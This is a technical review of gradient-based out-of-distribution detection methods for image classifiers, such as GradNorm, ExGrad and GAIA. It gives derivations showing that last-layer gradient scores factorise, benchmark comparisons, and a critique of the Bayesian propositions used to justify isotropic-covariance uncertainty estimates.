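Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, expected the opposite. Their target is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. A familiar input usually produces a confident prediction, which is far from uniform, so making it uniform should require a large change to the weights. An unfamiliar input should produce a less confident prediction and a smaller gradient. Their method, GradNorm, has four steps:

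1. Run the network on the input to obtain the features *h* and the probabilities $p_k$.
2. Measure how far the probabilities are from uniform, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
3. Compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights of the last layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of all entries of the gradient. This sum is called the L1 norm.

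A high value means the input is familiar. The method needs no training data, and its one optional setting, the temperature that divides the logits, stays at 1.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101, a large image classifier that Google trained on ImageNet and released. The OOD inputs were 10,000 photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, 10,000 photographs of scenes from each of SUN and Places, and 5,640 images of textures. From the first three collections, they used only classes that do not occur in ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95, for which lower is better, and the average AUROC.

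| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 63.7% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| ODIN | 62.7% | 71.7% | 76.3% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 82.6% |
| Energy score | 64.9% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 80.9% | 71.0% | 82.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance (uses training data) | 96.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 52.2% | 81.7% | 62.0% |
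| GradNorm | 50.0% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 61.4% | 54.7% | 86.3% |

GradNorm reduced the average FPR95 by 16 percentage points compared with the energy score, the next best method. This was a large improvement in 2021, but other methods have since done better. *GAIA* (2023) lists an average FPR95 of 32.2% and an AUROC of 93.4% for ASH-B, an activation shaping method, on the same network and OOD images.

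Even in the original experiments, how large GradNorm's advantage was depended on the network and the measure. On a DenseNet-121, another ImageNet classifier, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 41.0%, compared with 51.3% for the energy score, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 88.1% and 87.3%. GradNorm did worse on larger networks, and its AUROC fell from 84.6% to 78.9% when Huang and colleagues used a version of the ResNetv2-101 with layers three times as wide.

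GradNorm's AUROC depends on which part of the network the gradients come from. It was highest, at 86.3%, with gradients of the last layer's weights. The last block of layers before it gave 85.1%, the first block 76.4%, and all weights together 81.1%. This is surprising for a method meant to use the gradients of a deep network, because the last layer's gradient adds the least to what one forward pass already provides.

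### GradNorm as a product of two simple quantities

For the last layer, Huang and colleagues showed that the gradient is not needed to calculate the score. Let *C* be the number of classes. The divergence from the uniform distribution *u* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) = -\ln C - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \ln p_k$$

By the softmax formula, $\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Substituting this and differentiating shows that the divergence changes with the logit $z_k$ at the rate $p_k - 1/C$. The logit in turn changes at the rate $h_i$ with the weight that connects feature *i* to class *k*. The entry of the gradient for that weight is therefore $h_i\,(p_k - 1/C)$. Adding up the absolute values of all entries gives

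$$\text{GradNorm} = \sum_i \sum_k |h_i|\,\Big|p_k - \frac{1}{C}\Big| = \|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} \Big|\frac{1}{C} - p_k\Big|$$

Here $\|h\|_1$ is the L1 norm of the features, or the feature length for short. The second factor depends only on the outputs and is twice the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of classes.

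The equation is exact, so GradNorm requires no backpropagation and takes about as much computation as the energy score. *GAIA* lists it as a method that has to process images one at a time, because ordinary backpropagation sums the parameter gradients over a batch. Computing GradNorm from the product avoids this limitation. The product also shows that GradNorm, like the other scores based on *h*, can't separate images that the earlier layers map to the same features.

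A temperature experiment by Huang and colleagues confirms the formula. Dividing the logits by a very small temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top class for almost any input. The output factor is then nearly constant, so GradNorm should rank inputs by feature length alone. At a temperature of 0.0625, GradNorm's average AUROC was 74.74%, compared with 74.65% for feature length alone.

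With the temperature at 1, the output factor alone had an AUROC of 81.7%. The product had an AUROC of 86.3%, which was better than either factor alone. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that longer features tend to produce larger logits and more confident predictions, so the two factors are related. But the product's higher AUROC shows that each factor contains some information that the other lacks.

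GradNorm relies on familiar inputs having longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, but they only tend to. *T2FNorm* (2023) explains this tendency by proposing that an active feature indicates something the network learned to recognise, so an image containing few such things activates few features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) also finds that many unfamiliar images have short feature vectors, but in some networks the length varies strongly between classes and between images of the same class. A familiar image from a class with short feature vectors can then look unfamiliar.

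This dependence may explain why GradNorm's results vary so much, since the feature length can be very informative for one network and misleading for another. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution and house numbers as OOD, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.7% on a ResNet-20, *GAIA* reports 76.1% on a ResNet-34, and Wang and Ji report 10.7%.

When there are many classes, GradNorm hardly distinguishes a confident prediction from one that is ambiguous between a few classes, because the output factor is nearly the same for both. With 1,000 classes, the factor is 1.998 if all the probability is on one class and 1.996 if two classes share it equally. It falls to 1.0 only when the probability is spread evenly over 500 classes. This insensitivity may help on ImageNet, where many familiar images are ambiguous between a few classes.

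### ExGrad and the effect of the target

In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) examined whether GradNorm's success depends on gradients. For comparison, they introduced another gradient score, ExGrad, which takes its target from the network's own prediction. ExGrad measures the size of the gradient of $\ln p_k$ for each class *k*, then averages these sizes, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

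For the last layer, ExGrad also reduces to a product. The logarithm $\ln p_k$ changes with its own logit at the rate $1 - p_k$ and with every other logit $z_j$ at the rate $-p_j$. The other probabilities add up to $1 - p_k$, so the absolute values of these rates add up to $2(1 - p_k)$. Multiplying by the feature length gives the L1 norm of the gradient for one class, $2(1 - p_k)\|h\|_1$. The average over classes is

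$$\text{ExGrad} = 2\,\|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k\,(1 - p_k)$$

The sum is zero for a completely confident prediction and largest for a uniform one. A high value therefore means that the input is unfamiliar, the opposite of what it means in GradNorm.

Suppose a familiar input has probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and a feature length of 10, and an unfamiliar one has probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and a feature length of 6. The table compares three targets, including the network's predicted class.

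| Target | L1 norm of the last-layer gradient | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform distribution (GradNorm) | $\lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_k \lvert 1/C - p_k\rvert$ | 10 × 1.133 = 11.33 | 6 × 0.133 = 0.80 |
| Predicted class | $2\lVert h\rVert_1 (1 - \max_k p_k)$ | 20 × 0.10 = 2.00 | 12 × 0.60 = 7.20 |
| Each class, weighted by its probability (ExGrad) | $2\lVert h\rVert_1 \sum_k p_k(1 - p_k)$ | 20 × 0.185 = 3.70 | 12 × 0.66 = 7.92 |

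A confident prediction is far from uniform but close to its own top class, so the same input can have a large or a small gradient depending on the target. When Huang and colleagues used the predicted class as the target on ImageNet, familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, the reverse of the result with a uniform target. This version was also a much worse detector, even after they changed the sign of the score, and its FPR95 on SUN was 48 percentage points higher than GradNorm's.

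In GradNorm, both factors are larger for the familiar input, so their product separates the two inputs more than either factor does alone. In ExGrad, the output factor is larger for the unfamiliar input, so multiplying by feature length reduces the separation when familiar inputs have longer features. The unfamiliar input's output factor is 3.6 times as large as the familiar input's, but its shorter features reduce the ratio of the scores to 2.1. If its feature length were 2 instead of 6, the unfamiliar input would score 2.64 and appear more familiar than the familiar input.

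Lee and AlRegib used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with "yes" as the target for every class. If a sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, converts each logit into its own probability, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $-(1 - \sigma(z_k))/C$. Igoe and colleagues instead describe the loss as the divergence from the uniform distribution, like GradNorm's, which would make the two original predictions directly contradict each other.

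Because of this, Lee and AlRegib's gradients depend on the overall level of the logits, as the energy score does. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (1, −2, −3) have the same softmax probabilities and so the same output factor in GradNorm. Under Lee and AlRegib's loss, the absolute rates sum to 0.26 for the first set and 0.70 for the second, so lower logits produce larger gradients if the features are equally long. It is therefore plausible that unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients with their target but smaller ones with GradNorm's.

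Later papers still differ on whether gradients are larger for familiar or unfamiliar inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains GradNorm on the basis that familiar inputs with confident predictions produce larger gradients, whereas *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) builds on a finding that gradients tend to be larger and more erratic on OOD inputs. Claims about gradient size mean little unless they specify the loss and the target.

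### An average gradient that is always zero

ExGrad measures the size of each gradient before averaging. The order matters, because the gradients themselves cancel when they are averaged with the network's own probabilities as weights. The gradient of $\ln p_k$ is the gradient of $p_k$ divided by $p_k$, so

$$\sum_k p_k \nabla \ln p_k = \sum_k p_k \frac{\nabla p_k}{p_k} = \nabla \sum_k p_k = \nabla 1 = 0$$

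The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the network's weights are, so the result holds for every input, familiar or not, and for the weights of every layer. In the example with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the derivatives of the three log-probabilities with respect to the first logit are 0.1, −0.9 and −0.9. Their average, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.09 − 0.045 − 0.045 = 0. GradNorm avoids this cancellation because it weights every class equally.

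Igoe and colleagues nevertheless included the squared length of this average gradient among their scores. They report an average AUROC of 72.5% for the gradient with respect to all weights and 74.1% for the last layer. A score that is zero for every input has an AUROC of exactly 50%, because it ties every pair. So the reported values must come from numerical error, unless the code computed something other than the printed formula.

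Numerical error could produce such values because it isn't necessarily random. Computers round each term before adding, so terms that should cancel leave a small remainder. This remainder tends to be larger when the terms are larger, as they are for uncertain predictions, so the score would be a noisy measure of the same quantities that ExGrad uses. An AUROC well above 50% therefore doesn't prove that a score measures what its formula describes.

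### Comparing gradient scores with their parts

Igoe and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. In the first, they took public networks trained on MNIST, house numbers or CIFAR-10 and tested each network with the other two datasets as OOD, giving six pairs, with 10,000 test images from each dataset. In the second, they repeated the ImageNet experiment of Huang and colleagues on the same type of network. The table gives the average AUROC, using last-layer gradients for GradNorm and ExGrad.

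| Score | A high value means | Small image sets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output factor of GradNorm | familiar | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Output factor of ExGrad | unfamiliar | 93.3% | 79.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | familiar | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Energy score | familiar | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| GradNorm | familiar | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad | unfamiliar | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Feature length × maximum probability | familiar | 91.3% | 82.1% |
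| Feature length × energy score | familiar | 89.6% | 87.9% |

On the small image sets, the output factors alone did better than the gradient scores that contain them. The differences are small, and the results vary between dataset pairs, with a standard deviation of about five to nine percentage points for most scores. GradNorm did better than its output factor in only one of the six pairs, CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where its AUROC was 99.5%, compared with 94.8% for the output factor.

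When computed on the last layer, another of their scores ranks inputs by feature length alone. It averages the L1 norms of the gradients with equal weight for every class, which gives $2\|h\|_1(1 - 1/C)$, whatever the network's outputs are. Its AUROC averaged 85.0% across the six pairs and ranged from 60.6% to 99.5%. The feature length is therefore a useful but unreliable sign of familiarity on these networks.

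Multiplying by the feature length can also hide small but useful differences in confidence. With ten classes, lowering the top probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers GradNorm's output factor by only about 1%, and a feature vector 1% longer cancels this out. The maximum probability alone would still rank the two inputs by confidence. Such small differences matter for networks that are nearly certain about most familiar images.

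On ImageNet, GradNorm did better than its output factor alone, so the feature length helped. Igoe and colleagues suggest that large networks are more overconfident, which makes their outputs alone less informative. The feature length multiplied by the energy score, which needs no gradient, did better than GradNorm on all four OOD datasets. This result is the strongest evidence in the study that GradNorm succeeds because it combines the features with the outputs, rather than because of some special property of gradients.

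ExGrad's poor result on ImageNet is consistent with the conflict between its two factors. The output factor alone had an AUROC of 79.9%, and multiplying it by the feature length reduced this to 69.4%. Igoe and colleagues also tried subtracting the output factor from 1 before multiplying, which should remove the conflict because both factors are then larger for familiar inputs. The AUROC was still only 74.8%, and they could not explain why.

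A likely explanation is that the reversed factor barely varied in their calculation. The product had AUROCs of 74.8%, 78.7%, 72.9% and 72.9% on the four OOD datasets, and Huang and colleagues had reported 74.3%, 78.7%, 72.8% and 72.8% for the feature length alone, so the reversed factor had almost no effect on the ranking. This would happen if the code averaged the terms $p_k(1 - p_k)$ over the 1,000 classes instead of summing them, since the average cannot exceed 0.001. If so, the scale of the factor caused the low AUROC, and a correct version might do much better.

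Igoe and colleagues also tried other measures of feature length. Instead of adding up the absolute values of the features, they raised each absolute value to a power *q*, added these up and raised the sum to the power 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.3 and the energy score as the second factor, the average AUROC on ImageNet was 91.7%, the best in the study. But they acknowledge that they chose this combination from 48 candidates using the test images, so the figure is too optimistic. The 87.9% for the simple product is a safer estimate of what the approach can do.

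### Do large gradients mean that the network needs new features?

Igoe and colleagues also questioned Lee and AlRegib's reasoning. A network could fit an artificial label for a single image by changing its prediction for that image alone, without learning anything general about similar images. A large gradient would then not show that the network lacks suitable features.

BatchGrad is a score designed to test this. It adds the log-probability of the test image to those of one labelled training image from each class, then measures the gradient of the total. This loss should be harder to fit without a real mapping from images to classes, because the network must stay correct on the training images. If gradients measure the need for new features, the gradient over all layers should be more informative than the last layer's, since the earlier layers compute the features.

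Instead, the AUROC averaged over the six pairs of small image sets was higher with the last layer only (92.5%) than with all layers (78.7%). Igoe and colleagues concluded that the need for new features does not explain the success of gradient scores.

The average makes this result look stronger than it is. With all layers, BatchGrad did no better than chance on the two pairs that use the CIFAR-10 network, with AUROCs of 50.5% and 50.2%. On the other four pairs, it averaged 92.9% with all layers and 92.8% with the last layer, so the whole difference comes from one network. In that network, the gradients of the training images, which are the same for every test image, may have been so much larger than the test image's gradient that they hid its effect. The experiment gives no sign that the earlier layers help, but it doesn't show that they generally do harm.

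Earlier layers also helped little in the other experiments. On the small image sets, ExGrad had an AUROC of 92.6% with all layers and 92.5% with only the last. GradNorm had 89.2% with all layers and 90.6% with only the last, and Huang and colleagues found a larger difference in the same direction on ImageNet.

### What the study leaves open

The factorisation shows that GradNorm and ExGrad don't need last-layer gradients, but it doesn't extend to earlier layers in the same form. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one input is still a product of two vectors, the activations entering the layer and the rates at which the loss changes with the values the layer computes, so its L1 norm still factorises. But these rates depend on the weights of all later layers and on which of their units are active, so the output probabilities alone don't determine them. In a convolutional layer, which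 applies the same weights at many positions of the image, the gradient is a sum of such products, and its norm doesn't factorise in general.

The way researchers combine layers could also hide useful information. When Igoe and colleagues used all layers, they combined the gradients in a single norm, so layers with many weights or large gradients could dominate the result. Lee and AlRegib kept the layers separate and found that some were more informative than others. A fair comparison of their approach with last-layer scores would need to combine the layers without training on OOD examples.

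Huang and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They trained Lee and AlRegib's detector with random noise in place of real OOD images and tested it on ImageNet. Its average FPR95 was worse than GradNorm's (70.2% against 54.7%), but it did better on textures (43.4% against 61.4%). Random noise is a poor substitute for photographs, so the test may understate how much useful information the layer-by-layer gradients contain. The texture result suggests that these gradients help with some inputs on which GradNorm is weak.

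Whether gradients are needed also remains an open question for other losses. *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025) uses gradient norms to find documents that are unfamiliar to a search model. The model is trained with a contrastive loss, which compares the representations of related and unrelated texts. It has no class probabilities, so the formula for GradNorm doesn't apply. Igoe and colleagues limit their conclusion to earlier methods and accept that gradients may contain useful information, so they don't rule out later scores such as REGrad.

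### Gradients with respect to activations: GAIA

*GAIA* uses gradients that measure how the network's output changes with each internal activation, rather than with each weight. These are called attribution gradients because researchers use them to show which parts of an image led to a prediction. The method is based on the idea that such explanations become messy when the image belongs to none of the known classes.

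The method has two versions, and in both a high score means the input is unfamiliar. GAIA-Z calculates the share of activations in each channel whose attribution gradient is not zero, since unfamiliar images produced far fewer zeros. GAIA-A averages the gradients within each channel, then divides the size of this average by the square root of a similar quantity for the final features, which is usually smaller for unfamiliar inputs. Both versions combine the channels by taking the square root of the sum of their squared values. Neither needs training data, and the only setting to tune is the choice of layers.

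On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had an average FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 26.4% for ASH-P and 64.3% for GradNorm. Using only the last block of layers raised GAIA-Z's FPR95 to 6.4%, so the earlier blocks helped on this network. The results were less consistent on other networks. On a different network trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 73.4% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the maximum softmax probability.

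On the ImageNet network that Huang and colleagues used, GAIA-A had an average AUROC of 91.9%, compared with 86.3% for GradNorm and 86.9% for GAIA-Z. GAIA-A worked best on this network when it used only the last block. ASH-B, which uses no gradients, did slightly better at 93.4%, although *GAIA* notes that ASH needs careful tuning. *GAIA* also reports weaker performance on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier for which researchers rarely use attribution gradients. These results suggest that gradients can provide more information than the last-layer product, but don't yet show a consistent advantage over methods that need only a forward pass.

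## Why a gradient norm could measure epistemic uncertainty

A user with a single network can't observe how much other plausible networks would disagree with it, but Wang and Ji argue that its gradients can be used to estimate this disagreement. If the plausible networks differ from the trained one only by small changes to the weights, the gradient should indicate how much their predictions vary. The calculus is sound, but most of the difficulties concern which changes to the weights are plausible.

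### The quantity to approximate

Mutual information equals the average KL divergence between each plausible network's prediction and the average of all their predictions. A single network does not reveal that average, so Wang and Ji adopt a substitute from Schweighofer and colleagues, the trained network's own prediction. With θ* for the trained weights and θ drawn from the posterior, the target is

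$$U(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x,\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

A high value means high uncertainty. In the earlier example, two equally plausible networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the user has the first, the divergence is 0 for the first and 1.76 nats for the second, so the target is their average, 0.88 nats. The mutual information is 0.37 nats, and the other 0.51 nats is the divergence between the average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), and the prediction of the user's network. The target is always the sum of these two parts, so it also includes how far the trained network's prediction is from the average prediction.

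### From the variance of an output to the squared gradient norm

Let $f$ be any single output, such as the probability of one class, and let $g$ be its gradient at the trained weights. For weights close to θ*, a first-order expansion gives

$$f(\theta) \approx f(\theta^*) + g^\top(\theta - \theta^*)$$

The first term is constant, so all the variance comes from the second. If the plausible weights have covariance matrix Σ, then

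$$\mathrm{Var}[f] \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g$$

Statisticians call this the delta method. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries describe how weights vary together. For a network with 11 million weights, Σ has about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ entries, and estimating them requires the training data. Isotropic covariance removes the problem by assuming that every weight has the same variance σ² and varies independently of the others. Then Σ = σ²*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and the variance becomes

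$$\mathrm{Var}[f] \approx \sigma^2 \|g\|^2$$

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, by Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, proposes this estimate with a class probability as the output. The unknown σ² is the same for every input, so it does not affect how one network's inputs rank. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that it does matter when comparing two networks, or epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

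### From the expected KL divergence to the Fisher information

The target *U* involves all classes at once, and it needs a second-order expansion. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx -\,\delta^\top \sum_c p_c \nabla \ln p_c \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Big(\sum_c p_c \nabla^2 \ln p_c\Big)\,\delta$$

The first sum is zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. For the second sum, differentiating $\ln p_c$ twice gives

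$$\nabla^2 \ln p_c = \frac{\nabla^2 p_c}{p_c} - \nabla \ln p_c\, \nabla \ln p_c^\top$$

Weighting by $p_c$ and adding over the classes turns the first part into the second derivative of the total probability, which is also zero. What remains is the negative of the Fisher information at the input:

$$F(x) = \sum_c p_c\, \nabla \ln p_c\, \nabla \ln p_c^\top, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$$

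Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence changes only the third-order and higher terms, so the result applies to *U* as well. Averaging over plausible weights centred on θ* with covariance Σ gives ½ tr(*F*(*x*)Σ), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses this general form as an OOD score, with a covariance estimated from the training data. With isotropic covariance it becomes

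$$U(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,F(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_c p_c\, \|\nabla \ln p_c\|^2$$

A single network is enough to compute this sum. The sum resembles ExGrad but uses squared norms. It also contains the variance estimate from the first-order expansion, because $p_c\|\nabla \ln p_c\|^2$ equals $\|\nabla p_c\|^2/p_c$. The Fisher trace therefore sums the squared gradient norms of the class probabilities, each divided by its probability, which gives unlikely classes more weight.

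### The Fisher trace of the last layer

For the last layer, the rates from the ExGrad derivation, multiplied by the features and then squared and added, give

$$\|\nabla \ln p_c\|^2 = \|h\|_2^2\,\Big(1 - 2p_c + \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

Here $\|h\|_2$ is the L2 norm, the ordinary length of the feature vector. The average over classes, weighted by their probabilities, is

$$\mathrm{tr}\,F(x) = \|h\|_2^2\,\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

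The second factor equals $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, the same as ExGrad's output factor, but the feature length is now squared. If we take the feature lengths from the ExGrad example, 10 and 6, as L2 lengths, the traces are 100 × 0.185 = 18.5 for the familiar input and 36 × 0.66 = 23.8 for the unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar input's feature length falls below about 5.3, it appears more certain than the familiar one. Confidence and feature length therefore conflict more strongly in the version that the Bayesian argument supports than in ExGrad.

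The square follows from the assumption about the weights. If every last-layer weight has independent noise with standard deviation σ, each logit has noise with standard deviation $\sigma\|h\|_2$, so a longer feature vector $h$ makes the logits more uncertain. A posterior based on data would instead have little variance along directions in which the feature vectors of familiar inputs are long.

Ambiguous inputs are also a problem. Epistemic uncertainty should fall most where data has accumulated, but for a familiar image with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), the output factor is 0.5 whether the network trained on ten similar images or ten million. More data would make σ² smaller, but equally for every input, so the image's rank would not change.

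### Does enough data make the posterior isotropic?

Wang and Ji justify isotropic covariance with their Proposition 3.1. It states that as the number of training examples *n* goes to infinity, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on θ* with covariance σ²*I*, where σ goes to zero. Their proof starts from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a classical result about large samples. Under suitable conditions, the theorem gives a normal posterior with covariance

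$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\,\bar F^{-1}$$

where $\bar F$ is the average Fisher information over the data. Both this matrix and σ²*I* shrink to zero, so their difference does too, and Wang and Ji conclude that one can replace the other.

This step fails because more data shrinks the covariance matrix in the formula without changing its shape. If the data determines one weight ten times as precisely as another, their variances differ by a factor of 100 at every sample size. The total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones, depends on such ratios. For these two weights, it is at least 0.50 for every σ and *n*.

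The theorem also has stricter conditions than the proposition, whose only stated conditions are a continuous likelihood and a θ* not on the boundary of the parameter space. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. The data can't determine the relative scale of these two sets of weights, so the Fisher information has no inverse and the formula for Σ doesn't apply.

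Proposition 3.2 deals with finite datasets. For a network with *d* parameters, it limits the total variation distance between the posterior and the isotropic distribution to at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\theta^*,\sigma^2 I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\theta^*,\Sigma_L)\big)} \;+\; c\,(c_3^2 + c_4)\,\frac{d^2}{n} \;+\; |c_3|\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Sigma_L$ is the covariance of the Laplace approximation, and $c_3$ and $c_4$ depend on higher derivatives of the log posterior. Wang and Ji infer that convergence is good when *n* is much larger than *d*². But the first term compares the shapes of two normal distributions, and it does not vanish as both distributions narrow. For the two weights above, it is at least 0.90 at every sample size.

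The other two terms are large in practice. The ResNet-18 that Wang and Ji trained on CIFAR-10 has about 11 million parameters, so *d*² is about 1.2 × 10¹⁴, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. This makes *d*²/*n* about 2.4 billion and *d*/√*n* about 49,000. No distance can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the constants are extremely small. Wang and Ji suggest that strict conditions are unnecessary when datasets are large and training uses data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image. For *n* to match *d*², augmentation would have to produce about 2.4 billion copies of each image, and these would not be independent examples.

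Wang and Ji take their bound from *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (2023), which notes that earlier results needed *n* to be much larger than *d*³. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein von Mises Theorem* (2023) also proves an error bound that grows with *d*/√*n*. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) constructs an example whose error is of that order, so no general theorem can weaken the requirement that *n* be much larger than *d*².

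Particular models can behave differently, as *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025) emphasises. Some bounds also replace the number of parameters with an effective dimension, which can be much smaller. According to *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (2022), one such bound goes to zero only if the cube of the effective dimension is small compared with *n*. For 50,000 images, the effective dimension would have to be well below 37. The large-sample theory does not establish whether a network's posterior is close to normal.

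A simple calculation suggests that the theory does break down here. With the Bernstein–von Mises covariance, the second-order formula gives an average uncertainty over familiar inputs of

$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar F\,\bar F^{-1}\big) = \frac{d}{2n}$$

For ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 this is about 110 nats. When the plausible weights are close together, the target should nearly equal the mutual information, which can't exceed 2.3 nats with ten classes. The large-sample covariance and the small-change expansion therefore can't both be accurate for this network.

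### Replacing noise in the weights with noise in the input

In Proposition 3.3, Wang and Ji state that for any small change to the weights, some small change to the input has the same effect on the output, and vice versa. To first order, this requires only that changes to the input can move the output in every direction that changes to the weights can. They then suggest replacing random noise in the weights with random noise added to the input, reasoning that the matching input change is a linear function of the weight change and so also follows a normal distribution.

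However, a linear function of isotropic noise need not be isotropic, and here the function differs from one input to the next. For example, in the one-weight model $f = \theta x$ with θ = 2, noise of size σ in the weight changes the output by 5σ at *x* = 5 and by σ at *x* = 1, whereas the same noise in the input changes it by 2σ at both. The two procedures rank the inputs differently, even though every change to the weight has a matching change to the input. The proposition therefore doesn't show that input noise measures the same thing as weight noise, though input noise may still be a useful score.

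### Do gradients vanish at familiar inputs?

According to Proposition 3.4, the gradient of the log-probability is zero at in-distribution inputs. In the proof, Wang and Ji consider unlimited training data in a small neighbourhood of an input. At the weights with the highest likelihood, the gradients for this data sum to zero. They assume that all the neighbours have the same label, which makes the gradients nearly equal, so each must be close to zero.

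The conclusion fails without that assumption. Suppose 70% of the neighbours belong to one class and 30% to another, and the network correctly predicts (0.7, 0.3). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the first logit is 0.3 for the first class and −0.7 for the second. The average over the labels is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, but neither gradient is zero. Even with a single label, the last layer's gradient approaches zero only as the predicted probability of that label approaches 1. The proposition therefore covers only familiar inputs whose labels are nearly certain and which the network fits nearly perfectly.

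The proof also assumes that the weights are the best possible for this one neighbourhood. A real network uses the same weights for all its inputs, and training balances the errors on different inputs against one another.

The proposition also does not show that gradients are large at unfamiliar inputs. Wang and Ji offer only the intuition that the network would need larger changes to represent them. The scaled inputs in the theorem of Hein and colleagues are a counterexample. As the scaling factor grows, a ReLU network's top probability approaches 1. The features grow at most in proportion to the factor, while $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ shrinks exponentially. For example, suppose an input has logits (4, 1, 0) and features of length 5, and both scale with the input. The last-layer Fisher trace is 3.0 for the original input, 0.56 when the factor is 2 and 0.005 when it is 4. The score therefore indicates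 increasing certainty as the input moves away from the training data.

### The bound behind ExGrad

Proposition 3.5 connects the target to ExGrad. For small random changes δ, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta^*)\,\|\,p(\theta^*+\delta)\big)\big] \;\le\; \Big(\sum_c p_c\,\|\nabla \ln p_c\|\Big)\;\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|$$

where the sum is ExGrad. The proof expands the divergence to first order and stops there. But that first-order term is the average gradient that is always zero, so the proof in effect bounds zero by a positive number. The inequality is still true for small enough changes, because the divergence shrinks with the square of their size and the right-hand side only in proportion to it.

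For the same reason, the bound becomes looser as the changes get smaller. Suppose the last layer has 512 features and three classes, and the familiar input from above has a feature length of 10. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected divergence is about 0.0009 nats and the bound is about 0.95, roughly a thousand times the divergence. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the bound is about ten thousand times the divergence. A loose upper bound is little help in telling which of two inputs is more uncertain, so it does not explain why ExGrad should rank inputs correctly.

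The second-order result connects ExGrad to the expected divergence better. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so ExGrad squared is at most the Fisher trace. In the example, ExGrad computed with L2 norms is 2.41, and its square, 5.8, is below the trace of 18.5. Under isotropic noise, a high ExGrad value therefore guarantees a high expected divergence. Wang and Ji's final score, REGrad, uses squared norms but weights them by the square root of each probability, so it also differs from the Fisher trace.

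### The case for isotropic covariance

Grünefeld and colleagues argue for isotropy on more practical grounds. They compare it with the realistic alternative for large models whose training data is unavailable, which is to estimate the covariance from substitute data. They don't claim that large samples make the posterior isotropic.

Such an estimate treats the weights that the substitute data uses as well determined and the others as uncertain. If the substitute data covers only some topics, the estimated uncertainty will be too low on those topics and too high elsewhere. Suppose the substitute estimate keeps only the variance of each weight, $\hat\Sigma_{ii}$, and ignores how weights vary together. Isotropy ignores this as well, so the two approaches share that error. They differ in the remaining error, which is

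$$\sum_i g_i^2\,(\Sigma_{ii} - \hat\Sigma_{ii}) \quad\text{for substitute data, and}\quad \sum_i g_i^2\,(\Sigma_{ii} - 1) \quad\text{for isotropy,}$$

where σ² is set to 1. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that the identity matrix contains no information about any dataset, so it can't favour the topics of an arbitrary one. The algebra only partly supports them, because the isotropic error still contains the true variances $\Sigma_{ii}$. It is therefore also related to the training data, and it is large wherever that data determined the weights well.

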